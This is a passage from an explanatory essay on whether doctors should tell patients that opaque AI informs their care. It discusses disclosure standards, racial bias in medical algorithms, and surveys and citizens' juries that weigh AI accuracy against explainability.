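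By this test, Helen should hear about the network, because whether to have the operation depends on her values and the score is the main reason for the operation. *When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2026) also adjusts the requirements to the case. It sorts uses of opaque systems into standard, innovative and experimental according to risk, and calls for more oversight as the risk rises.

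*Race in the Machine* makes a different argument for disclosure. Medical AI probably reflects centuries of unequal care, so it would be unjust to leave people of colour unaware that such systems are managing their health. The paper proposes reforming informed consent to address this. Cohen agrees that bias is a real problem but doubts that consent law can solve it. Hardly any doctors could have known that the cost-predicting algorithm described earlier disadvantaged Black patients, so few could have warned them. Regulators are better placed to look for such faults before a system reaches patients. But once someone finds that a system works less well for a particular group, patients in that group have an obvious interest in being told.

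### What people say they want

The patient-based standard depends partly on what patients care about. Cohen cites a 2017 survey that asked more than 11,000 people in several countries whether they would let a robot operate on them if studies showed that it did better than a doctor. For major surgery, such as a heart operation, 69% of respondents in Nigeria were willing, compared with 27% in the UK. This suggests that better results are not the only thing that matters to many people, although the survey asked about robots that operate, not software that advises a surgeon. Opinions may also change as people get used to AI, which Cohen points out depends partly on whether doctors tell them about it.

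van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, asked people to weigh accuracy against explanation after several days of discussion. In February 2019, two citizens' juries met in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, who spent five days questioning experts and debating. They considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and judging whether offenders were likely to reoffend. For each, they chose among three imaginary systems:

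| System | Stroke | Kidneys | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate than experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors stressed that accuracy saves lives and avoids wasting kidneys. They also noted that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors made the diagnosis. Outside medicine, they wanted explanations so that rejected applicants could improve and people could spot bias. This fits the philosophers' view that explanations matter most to people who need to challenge a decision or change their behaviour.

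The jurors clearly preferred accuracy in medicine, but the study's design may have encouraged this. In the medical cases, the witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two cases, jurors heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from people whom such systems would judge. The researchers also chose the accuracy levels to make the options distinct rather than realistic.

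More importantly for Helen, neither medical case involved a patient choosing between treatments. Someone with a stroke needs a fast, correct diagnosis, and hardly anyone on a waiting list would turn down a well-matched kidney because the match came without an explanation. The jurors were also voting on which system the health service should buy, and a person can want the most accurate system and still want her surgeon to tell her that nobody can explain its advice.

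Doctors may value explanations more than patients do. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians, 88% of whom preferred explainable AI, though the survey didn't include a trade-off with accuracy. The researchers suggest doctors may feel this way because they have to answer for the decision.

A 2022 study, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar preference for accuracy among the general public. Participants used a slider to trade accuracy against explanation in five applications of AI. They valued explanations but put accuracy first, particularly when the stakes were high. They had read in the instructions that more accurate AI is often harder to explain, although, as Rudin argues, that isn't true of every task.
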